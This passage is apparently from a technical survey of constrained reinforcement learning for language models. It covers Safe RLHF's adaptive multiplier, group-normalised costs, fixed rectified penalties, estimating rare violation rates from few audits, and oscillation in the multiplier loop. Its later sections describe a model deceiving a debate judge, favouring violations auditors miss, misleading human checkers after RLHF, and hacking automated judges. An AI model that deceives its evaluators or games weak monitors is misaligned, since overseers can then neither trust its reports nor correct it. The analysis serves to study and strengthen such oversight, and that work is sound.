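Safe RLHF describes this limit as a control on the probability of harmful responses, but the limit applies to the average score, which is only loosely connected to that probability. Because scores are not confined to 0 and 1, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 10% of responses are harmful and score +8, and the rest score −1, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0. The stricter limit of −3 also allows 10% harmful responses if the safe ones score −4.5. An indicator cost like the one in the debate example doesn't have this problem, because its average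 is the violation rate.

### The policy loss and the multiplier update

For a given λ, the policy learns to maximise

(reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight. At λ = 9, reward has a weight of 10% and cost 90%. Because the weights always add up to 1, a large λ shifts the update towards reducing harm without making it much bigger. But once λ is large, raising it further adds little to the cost weight, which only goes from 90% to 99% as λ rises from 9 to 99.

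As in ordinary RLHF, a further penalty discourages the policy from drifting from its initial model. Safe RLHF subtracts this penalty from the reward and adds it to the cost, so its overall weight after the division by 1 + λ does not depend on λ.

Dual ascent would now add a multiple of the excess to λ. Safe RLHF adjusts the logarithm of λ instead:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d).

The paper's J_C already has the limit subtracted, so it equals the excess written here as J_C − d. The learning rate α was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. The rule follows from adjusting ln λ rather than λ, since the slope of λ(J_C − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(J_C − d). The rule keeps λ positive, so the program never has to clip it at zero.

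The program estimates J_C with a moving average of the cost model's scores. The published settings are 16 prompts on each of eight graphics cards and two responses per prompt, which implies about 256 new scores per step.

### A delay built into the logarithm

One step of this rule multiplies λ by exp(αλ(J_C − d)). When the step is small, λ therefore changes by about αλ²(J_C − d), whereas dual ascent with the same rate would change it by α(J_C − d). The factor λ² makes the rule very slow when λ is small. If the excess stays at some value e, the number of steps from λ₀ to λ₁ is about

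(1/λ₀ − 1/λ₁)/(αe).

With α = 0.04 and an excess of 1, this gives about 225 steps for a rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 22 for a rise from 1 to 10. The table gives the counts from applying each rule step by step.

| Rise in λ | Dual ascent | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 23 steps | 227 steps |
| 1 to 10 | 225 steps | 24 steps |

Once λ passes 10, it grows rapidly. If the excess is still 1, three more steps take λ past 100, although dividing by 1 + λ limits the effect on the policy.

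Dai and colleagues write that any change in harm is "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". This is a fair description when λ is around 1 or higher, and they started it at 1 or 0.5, but not after a long period of compliance, when λ has become small and has to grow again. Their published training curve for the first round covers about 300 steps, so a delay of 225 steps would take up most of a run.

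The delay can be much longer when costs are violation rates, because the excess is then a few hundredths instead of 1. In the debate example with B = 10, suppose again that the developer can count every violation and the model adapts fully to each new λ. Setting α to 0.25 makes the logarithmic rule about as fast as dual ascent with η = 20 when λ is near 9. But if λ has fallen to 0.1, dual ascent raises it past 1 in a single update, while the logarithmic rule needs about 410 iterations, during which the model commits violations in 9% to 10% of debates. Keeping λ from falling below 1 would avoid this part of the delay.

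### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023, and called the models from the three rounds Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new responses, labelled them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

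On an evaluation set weighted towards dangerous requests, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

Not all of this improvement can be attributed to the multiplier, because the data, the attack prompts and both scoring models also changed between rounds. A separate comparison isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the models improved less than with the adaptive multiplier.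 As with the searches by Roy and colleagues and by Ramirez and colleagues, a finer grid might have found a good fixed weight.

These results are not evidence about rare audits, because the cost model scored every response. Each update of λ used a fresh average of hundreds of scores, and human judgments entered only before and after reinforcement learning. A cost model removes most of the sampling noise but adds its own errors. Suppose a classifier with the unified model's accuracy of about 86% judged 1,000 debates, 10 of which contained a violation, and made errors equally often on honest and dishonest debates. It would flag about 9 of the violations and 140 of the honest debates, for a measured rate of 14.9%. Even if the model never deceived the judge, the measured rate would be 14.2%, and dual ascent with a limit of 1% would keep raising λ indefinitely. The developer could correct for a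 known error rate, but would need to know it to within a fraction of a percentage point, and it would have to stay the same as the model changed.

### Successors

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* extends it to models that handle images as well as text, and reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. Some other successors replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. Others, such as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), change how the policy and multiplier updates account for expected changes in each other. The original scoring models also remain in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a very small language model against the Beaver project's unified reward and cost models,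 with a cap on the multiplier.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, remove the feedback loop by freezing the language model and choosing λ once. This works because the penalty for drifting from the original model gives a known formula for the best policy at each λ. The formula multiplies the original probability of each response by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The program samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts, scores them, and reweights the same samples for each λ it tries. The average cost never increases as λ rises, so repeatedly halving the search range finds the value that meets the limit.

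In use, the system can generate several responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Since the model never adapts to λ, there is no lag. However, Chittepu and colleagues warn that the chosen λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the ones used to set it. Their method also needs a cost for every sampled response, which a slow human audit again can't supply.

### Normalising rewards and costs within a group

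Safe RLHF uses PPO, which needs a critic to estimate whether a response did better than expected. Many developers now prefer group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need one. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

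A multiplier can be applied before or after the normalisation step in this calculation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) normalises reward and cost separately and then applies the multipliers, with all the weights, including the one on reward, adding up to 1. The paper shows that combining reward and cost into one number before normalising interferes with the multiplier. The standard deviation of the combined number depends on λ, so changing the weight of one constraint also rescales the reward and every other constraint. Measured against separately normalised signals, each component's effective weight is then its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combination.

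The debate example shows how much the order can matter when violations are rare. In a group of eight debates on the same question, with four wins, four losses and no violations, a win earns 1 and a loss 0. If the program combines reward and cost before normalising, each win has an advantage of +1 and each loss −1, whether the weight on reward is 0.1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. If it normalises them separately and then combines them, the advantages are ±0.1 or ±0.01, in proportion to the weight. At a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation. In those groups, combining first keeps the reward's effect at full strength however high the multiplier has risen.

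Separate normalisation also penalises a rare violation more heavily than a common one at the same λ. A single violation in a group of eight has a normalised cost of 2.65, while each of four violations in a group of eight has a normalised cost of 1. As a result, λ is no longer the penalty per violation in units of reward. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. An adaptive multiplier can partly compensate for this because it keeps changing until the measured violation rate matches the limit.

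In experiments, combining the signals before normalising them enforced the constraints too strongly in one task and too weakly in another. In a small grid world with limits of 1% on touching lava and on running low on battery, it drove both rates close to zero even though the learned multipliers were small. In a driving benchmark, a model built from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters had to meet each of three safety requirements 99% of the time. Combining first left the car outside the permitted area too often, although the multiplier for that constraint was near its maximum. In the benchmark's real scenes, the car stayed within the permitted area in 92.8% of cases with separate normalisation and 88.7% with combining first, both below the 99% target.

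Separate normalisation also gave better overall results than combining first, but it did not always beat PPO with a multiplier and a critic. In the benchmark's harder, synthetic driving scenes, PPO had an overall score of 0.536, compared with 0.516 for separate normalisation and 0.436 for combining first. On school mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 89.1% correctly with PPO, 88.7% with separate normalisation and 73.1% with combining first. With 3 billion parameters, separate normalisation did best, with 80.2%, compared with 64.2% for PPO. The experiments are good evidence for normalising separately if a developer has already chosen GRPO, although in all of them a program checked every attempt.

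### The case for a fixed, rectified penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the adaptive multiplier is unnecessary. They maximise

J − λ max(0, J_C − d)

with a λ that never changes. The "max" rectifies the penalty: it is zero while the average cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it. An ordinary fixed penalty charges for every violation, including those that the limit allows.

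In the debate example with B = 10, the model gains from each further violation until it reaches 1%. Each violation beyond that gains at most 9 and incurs a penalty of λ, so any λ of 9 or more makes exactly 1% the best rate. If B rises to 12, any λ of 11 or more does the same, so a developer who sets λ to 20 at the start never has to adjust it. An ordinary fixed penalty of 20 would stop violations completely. The rectified penalty also works in the variant where each violation gains more than the last, provided λ is above about 60.5. A steady 1% is then better for the model than violating in every debate or in none.

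Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because a finite weight reproduces the solution of the constrained problem. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for constrained policy optimization, provided the fixed weight is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Exactness depends on the penalty's sharp corner at the limit. If the penalty were ρ(v − 0.01)² above the limit, the debate model would exceed the limit by 9/(100 + 2ρ), which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight, and that exactness at a finite weight requires additional conditions. They also warn that large weights amplify the noise in policy gradients and can make the policy too cautious.

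Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove exactness for each update of their own algorithm. The proof relies on the problem having a concave objective and convex constraints when written in terms of the policy's probabilities. This structure generally does not hold when the problem is written in terms of a neural network's parameters. Milosevic and colleagues still treat the penalty weight as a hyperparameter in their experiments, and vary it on a schedule during training.

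### How large the penalty has to be

Exactness requires a λ above the optimal multiplier, which the developer does not know. Pandit and colleagues give a condition on λ that does not depend on that multiplier. Their theorem states that if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under that λ exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

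In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε receives a penalty of more than R_max, so its total is below zero. A policy within the limit receives no penalty, so the proof puts its total at zero or above, and the violating policy cannot be the best. This last step assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward, which the theorem does not state. Doubling the required λ repairs the proof.

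The theorem's condition can require a much larger λ than the penalty needs to be exact. If a debate earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the condition requires a λ of 1,000 to keep the excess below 0.1 percentage points, although 9 is enough in the toy model. Pandit and colleagues trained with λ = 20, costs between 0 and 1, and rewards from a learned model. Their settings clip scores at 50, and with rewards that large the theorem would allow an excess of 2.5, which is more than the full range of the cost. They say that they use a moderate λ in practice and do not calculate R_max. The "certifiable" guarantee therefore does not cover the model they tested, and the evidence for that model comes from the experiments.

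### What the experiments compare

Pandit and colleagues both fixed the penalty and trained a new cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They then tested every combination of cost model and training objective on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
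|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

With either cost model, the fixed penalty produced safer and more helpful responses than the adaptive multiplier. The same four combinations ranked in the same order on the paper's own test prompts, with 64.0%, 70.3%, 75.3% and 93.6% of responses safe. This comparison is the most direct evidence against the adaptive multiplier in language-model training.

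However, the comparison may put the multiplier at a disadvantage. Safe RLHF's scores range from roughly −20 to 20, while the new cost model's lie between 0 and 1, so the excess over a threshold of 0.5 is at most 0.5. If the learning rate α was not raised to compensate, the logarithmic update would have been very slow. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 0.5, λ would need about 45 steps to rise from 1 to 10, and about 450 to rise from 0.1 to 1.

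The paper's criticism of the old cost model is also weakened by the loss that Dai and colleagues print, which includes both safety labels every time a pair appears. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons outnumber labels, since K responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K labels. In the printed loss, however, the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. In Pandit and colleagues' toy example, a safe response gets an unsafe score of +0.1 because annotators keep ranking it as more harmful than an even safer one. With the printed loss, the same response scores −0.45, which is safe.

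They also tested the old model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues reported about 86%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different thresholds. Until someone explains the gap, neither figure is a firm basis for comparing the cost models.

### The reply from fixed weights

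Safe RLHF did better than seven fixed weights, but those were ordinary penalties, which keep rewarding the model for lower costs after it has met the limit. The results show that an ordinary fixed weight is hard to choose, but not whether a rectified one is.

Pandit and colleagues' tests suggest that choosing λ is still fairly hard. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. When they fixed it at 30, the cost model scored every response as safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply. They settled on 20 after trying several values, and they list the choice of λ as a limitation of the method because it depends on the task. In the exact-penalty theory, once λ is large enough, raising it further changes nothing. The loss of helpfulness at 30 therefore suggests that practical training, with its noisy gradients and small number of updates, does not follow the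 theory.

Rare audits would remove the main advantage of rectification. In practice, the method compares each batch's average cost with the limit and applies the cost gradient, with weight λ, only if the average is over. With 20 audits, a single finding puts the batch over the 1% limit, so the penalty applies whenever an audit finds anything. When the audits find nothing, the cost gradient is zero, so leaving it out changes nothing. The rectified penalty therefore has the same effect on the model as an ordinary fixed penalty. A λ of 20 would stop violations entirely instead of holding them at 1%, and a λ of 9 would again be too low once B rises to 12.

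## Estimating a rare violation rate from few audits

Every method described so far compares a measured violation rate with the limit. With only 20 audits per iteration, the typical measurement error is larger than the excess over the limit that the method has to detect. More audits reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to auditors' mistakes.

### The error of an audited share

Suppose the developer picks n debates at random from the current policy's batch, and the auditor makes no mistakes. Let X be 1 if an audited debate contains a violation and 0 otherwise. X equals 1 with probability v, so its mean is v. Its variance is the mean of X² minus v², and since X² always equals X, the variance is v − v², or v(1 − v). The measured rate is the average of n such numbers. Its mean is v, so it is right on average, and its variance is

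v(1 − v)/n.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Dividing the standard error by v gives the relative error:

√((1 − v)/(nv)).

For small v this is close to 1/√(nv), where nv is the average number of violations the audits find. If violations become ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as many audits to keep the same relative error. The number of unaudited debates makes no difference, so 20 audits are equally informative whether the policy produced 1,000 debates or a million.

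| True violation rate | Standard error with 20 audits | Relative error with 20 audits | Audits needed for a relative error of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 points | 67% | 144 |
| 3% | 3.8 points | 127% | 518 |
| 1% | 2.2 points | 222% | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 points | 707% | 15,984 |

In the debate example, a penalty of 9 lets the rate rise to 3% once B reaches 12. The true excess over the limit is then 2 points, and the standard error is 3.8. The table gives the probability of each measured rate:

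| Measured rate | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.8% | 54.4% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 33.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| 15% or more | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Audits therefore find no violations in more than half of all iterations for a model that violates at 3%, three times the limit. A single finding is weak evidence that a model exceeds the limit, because a model exactly at the limit produces at least one in 18% of iterations. Two findings in one batch would be strong evidence, but at a true rate of 3% they occur in only 12% of iterations.

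The formulas also assume that debates are chosen at random. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator reviews only episodes containing states unlike those already reviewed. This trains a cost model efficiently, but the share of reviewed episodes that are unsafe does not estimate the policy's violation rate.

### What clean audits can establish

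A batch with no findings still puts an upper limit on the true rate. The exact 95% bound is the value of v at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%. With no findings in n audits, the condition is

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 20 clean audits, the bound is 13.9%. For 20 audits with one finding, the corresponding calculation gives 21.6%.

When v is small, ln(1 − v) is about −v, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This common shortcut is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples larger than 30. With 20 audits it gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure.

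To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 clean audits, which takes 15 iterations. If the developer finds one violation, the requirement rises to 473 audits, or 24 iterations. A model that violates in 0.5% of debates, half the limit, still has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 audits.

The bound is a poor substitute for the estimate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. In the debate example, even a model that never deceives the judge would get a bound of 13.9% after every batch. A developer who used the bound instead of the measured rate would keep raising the penalty on that model.

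### Pooling audits from several iterations

The calculation of 299 audits assumes that they all examine the same policy, but during training the policy changes after every batch. If all 300 audits from 15 iterations are clean, the developer can conclude that the average violation rate of those 15 policies is probably below 1%, but not that the latest policy's rate is. If the first 14 policies never violated and the latest does so in 3% of debates, there is still a 54% chance that all 20 of its audits are clean.

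Averaging over several iterations therefore reduces the standard error but adds error from using old policies. Suppose the violation rate has risen by 0.2 percentage points per iteration, from 0.2% fourteen iterations ago to 3% now. The table shows what the developer would measure by pooling the most recent audits. The last column combines the two errors.

| Iterations pooled | Audits | Average measured rate | Standard error | Typical total error |
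|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.0% | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.6% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2.1% | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 15 | 300 | 1.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

Pooling audits from 10 iterations cuts the total error by nearly two-thirds, but the pooled estimate misses almost half of the excess. The best number of iterations to pool depends on how fast the rate is changing, which the developer cannot see. Pooling also adds to the delay in the feedback loop, because the estimate responds late to changes in the rate.

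Roy and colleagues ran into this problem when training video-game agents with soft actor-critic, which improves the policy using a store of up to a million past steps. Old steps are acceptable for that purpose, but λ should respond to what the current policy does. Updating λ after every step on fresh data alone would mean measuring the violation rate from a single step. Holding the policy still while collecting a large fresh batch would make learning much slower. In early experiments, they updated the multipliers very often on large batches that included many steps from older policies. The multipliers overshot badly and had trouble settling.

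For the arena, Roy and colleagues compromised by updating the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only the latest 2,000 steps for each multiplier update. Each batch mixes about ten versions of the policy, but each step counts towards only one multiplier update. In a larger game world, they updated the multipliers at every step from the latest 5,000 steps, with a learning rate 600 times smaller. They describe the overshoot without giving figures, so their account is evidence that the trade-off exists but doesn't support any particular batch size. They had far more data than the debate developer. If the steps were independent, 2,000 of them would measure a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.2 points, a tenth of the error with 20 audits. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real error was probably larger.

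### Auditors who miss violations or see false ones

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers who meet a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Let s be the auditor's sensitivity, the probability of flagging a debate that contains a violation. Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability of flagging a debate that does not. The audits then measure, on average,

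m = sv + f(1 − v).

Suppose the auditor catches half of all violations (s = 50%) and never flags a compliant debate (f = 0). The measured rate is then half the true rate. If the multiplier brings the measured rate down to the 1% limit, the true rate is still 2%, or 20 violations in 1,000 debates.

False positives make training stricter than the developer intended. With s = 100% and f = 0.5%, the measured rate reaches 1% when the true rate is about 0.5%. The two kinds of error can also nearly cancel out by chance. With s = 50% and f = 0.5%, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of 1.01%.

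If f is 2%, no policy can meet the limit, for the same reason as with the 86%-accurate classifier earlier. With η = 20, λ keeps rising by an average of 0.2 per iteration even if the model never violates. Roy and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation by giving an agent the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the critic's errors became very large and the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that the weights added up to 1 prevented the collapse, but a rescaled penalty would still be based on a false measurement.

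The false-positive rate may fall during training if the model learns what auditors misread. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker wrongly rejected answers in English. A debater could similarly learn to avoid honest but unusual steps, which might bring the measured rate within the limit but make the debater overly cautious.

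Automated judges are a cheaper alternative to human auditors, but false-positive rates above 1% are common among them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets each language-model judge's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that decides whether two reviewers made the same criticism has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Such rates can be harmless when half the cases are positive, but either would make a 1% limit on violations unreachable, because the judge would be expected to flag more than 1% of cases even if none were violations.

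Accuracy also depends heavily on the material being audited. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for catching models that cheat on their tasks, the best judges exceed 93% accuracy, but the four strongest are 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on sources of long transcripts with many tool calls than on the other open-ended sources. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the recorded outcome missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. With such an auditor, s is smaller than f, so the measured rate falls as violations increase, and dual ascent would move λ in the wrong direction.

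An auditor can notice violations and still have low sensitivity if its verdict ignores what it noticed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes café orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Since it caught none of the 23, the rule of three puts its sensitivity below about 13%. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125. These notes did not affect the final verdict, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules.

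### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows s and f, solving the formula for v gives an estimate of the true rate:

v = (m − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it, with a confidence interval, for evaluations judged by a language model.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows the estimator's weakness at low rates with an example. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%, and correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from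 uncertainty about the false-positive rate, which the earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

The debate developer would face the same difficulty. With f near 2%, measuring it to within a standard error of 0.2 points requires 4,900 audits of debates already known to be honest, which would use the entire audit budget for 245 iterations. If s is 80% and the developer assumes that f is 2% when it is really 3%, a clean model gets a corrected rate of 1.3%, and λ keeps rising even though the model commits no violations.

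The correction can also give impossible results. With s = 80% and f = 2%, the corrected rate is −2.6% for a batch with no findings and 3.8% for a batch with one. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because the estimate of f was based on three labels.

The developer has to keep negative corrected rates rather than replace them with zero, because they offset the high ones. Aggarwal (2026) notes in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* that discarding the negative part of an unbiased measurement biases it upwards. If the debate model violates in exactly 1% of debates, 57% of its batches contain no flags and get the corrected rate of −2.6%. Counting those batches as zero raises the average corrected rate from 1% to 2.5%.

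No correction can help when a check never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that the café chatbot's flag rate of zero does not show how common defects are. The formula returns zero whenever m and f are both zero, whatever the true rate is.

### An unknown constant error

Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* that no algorithm can compensate for an auditor's unknown error rates if the measured constraint values contain an unknown constant error.

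The proof compares two problems. Both maximize a number x between −1 and 1, but the first requires x ≤ a and the second requires x ≤ −a, where a lies between 0 and 1. The true excess is therefore x − a in the first problem and x + a in the second. Suppose the measurement adds a constant error of a in the first problem and −a in the second. Both measurements then equal x, so no number of them can distinguish the problems, and any method must treat the two alike. Whatever x it chooses, the shortfall from the optimum in the first problem and the violation in the second add up to at least 2a, so one of them is at least a.

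The same argument applies to the debates. Suppose the model knows a second kind of trick that auditors never recognise, and it uses this trick either never or in 0.5% of debates, in addition to the violations they can see. Penalties have no effect on the second trick because no audit flags it. If the developer holds the measured rate at the 1% limit, the true rate may be 1.5%. Holding it at 0.5% is safe in both cases but may give up half of the violations the limit allows, and the reward they bring. The best compromise is 0.75%, which leaves the true rate a quarter of a percentage point above or below the limit. More audits by the same auditors would not reduce this error.

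Random errors do much less damage than a constant bias. Aggarwal studies learners that see each constraint value with random error but no bias. His algorithm keeps the total overspend over T rounds to order √(T log T), so the average overspend per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. A constant error of size *a* allows an overspend of *a* in every round, or *aT* in total. His theorem covers convex problems, and neural network training is not convex, but the contrast explains why a learner can meet an average limit when audits are noisy but not when the auditor is biased.

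Aggarwal also considers a stricter goal, in which good rounds may not make up for bad ones. Aggarwal proves that even if the noise is unbiased, no algorithm that doesn't know the noise's distribution can keep both the lost reward and the total violation growing more slowly than T. In the debate example, few audits might therefore be enough to keep the average over a long run near 1%, but not to keep every iteration at or below 1%.

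If the auditor's error is the same for two policies, the developer can still tell which one violates more, given enough audits, but not where either violation rate stands relative to the limit. Loginov and colleagues' method solves this by requiring some measurements of the constraint with at most a small, bounded systematic error. For the developer, that means auditing some debates whose true status is already known.

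Guessing the error is less reliable. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model that sometimes classified safe states as unsafe, which made their agents too cautious. They tried raising the violation limit by a fixed amount to compensate, and a simulated car that had to drive in a circle then performed better. When the model's only mistakes are false alarms, a policy that keeps measured violations within the original limit also keeps true violations within it. With the raised limit, this guarantee holds only if the added amount is no larger than the bias, which they could not calculate in advance.

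### How training can weaken the auditor

The calculations above treat s as a fixed property of the auditor, but it also depends on which violations the model commits. Suppose the model uses two kinds of flawed step equally often. The auditor catches 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so s is 55%. With λ = 9, the first kind carries an average penalty of 8.1 and the second only 1.8. If both gain the same reward, training will suppress the first kind and leave the second. Sensitivity then falls to 20%, and a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of 5% instead of 1.8%. This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive the auditor.

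Experiments with human judges have found a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people checked answers from a language model before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a text and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks, and they accepted wrong answers substantially more often. Wrong answers from models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

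Automated judges are vulnerable too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small language models on the verdicts of a larger one. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained no measurable accuracy when trained on the judge's verdicts, but gained 5.4 percentage points when trained with correct marking. At one stage, the strongest judge accepted a fluent solution that ended by wrongly adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Judges can also fail without training pressure when the material changes. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of self-improving driving and robot policies, one judge's false-positive rate rose from 16.4% to 38.3% when it assessed driving in Boston, which was not in its training data.

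The decline is not inevitable. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that systematic errors behave much like random noise if the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one experiment it reviews, faulty programming tests accepted some wrong answers, but the share of such answers did not grow over 800 training steps. The debate model is at greater risk because it earns a full reward for every deception that both the judge and the auditor miss.

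A developer therefore cannot rely on a single measurement of s for the whole run. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how well the same judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Using one model's figures to correct the other's results could reverse which model appeared more accurate. Successive policies in one training run usually differ less than two unrelated models do, but the differences accumulate. Rechecking s requires known violations, which regular audits seldom find when the rate is near 1%.

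## How delay makes the multiplier overshoot and oscillate

Pooling audits from several iterations makes the measured violation rate more accurate but less current. Updating λ from a late measurement can push it past its right value, so that the violation rate swings above and below the limit instead of settling. Delay has this effect even when the measurements have no random error, so we assume for now that the auditors measure every rate exactly.

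### Dual ascent as integral control

*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained optimization as a control problem, like holding a car near a target speed with cruise control. The learner's parameter updates are the system under control, the constraint violation is the measurement, and the multiplier is the input that the controller sets. Dual ascent is a form of integral control, so it sets the multiplier from the sum of past errors.

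Integral control is attractive because it leaves no lasting error. Åström and Murray give a short proof in *Feedback Systems* (2020). If λ and the excess over the limit both settle at constant values, the excess must be zero, because any other value would keep changing the sum and λ would keep moving. The proof applies to a neural network as well as a toy example because it needs no model of the system, but it does assume that the loop settles.

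Suppose that B has risen to 12 in the debate example while λ is still 9, so the violation rate is heading for 3%. λ rises as long as the rate is above the 1% limit, even after the rate has begun to fall, so λ peaks when the rate returns to 1%. If λ is above 11 by then, the rate keeps falling past the limit. λ then falls until the rate climbs back to 1%, and if λ is below 11 at that point, the rate overshoots again.

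The peak of λ thus comes a quarter of a cycle after the peak of the violation rate. If the rate is 0.01 + a sin(ωt), adding up the excess over 0.01 makes λ vary as −(ηa/ω) cos(ωt). Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift in their training curves and call it characteristic of badly tuned integral control. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the oscillations to the delay between policy updates and multiplier updates. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the same delay and to the drift in the system as the policy changes.

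### The damped oscillator

The mathematics of these swings is older than deep reinforcement learning. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied a neural network whose state x should minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. The state moves downhill on f + λg, while λ changes at the rate ηg. Differentiating the first rule and substituting the second removes the separate equation for λ and leaves

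x″ + Ax′ + ηg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

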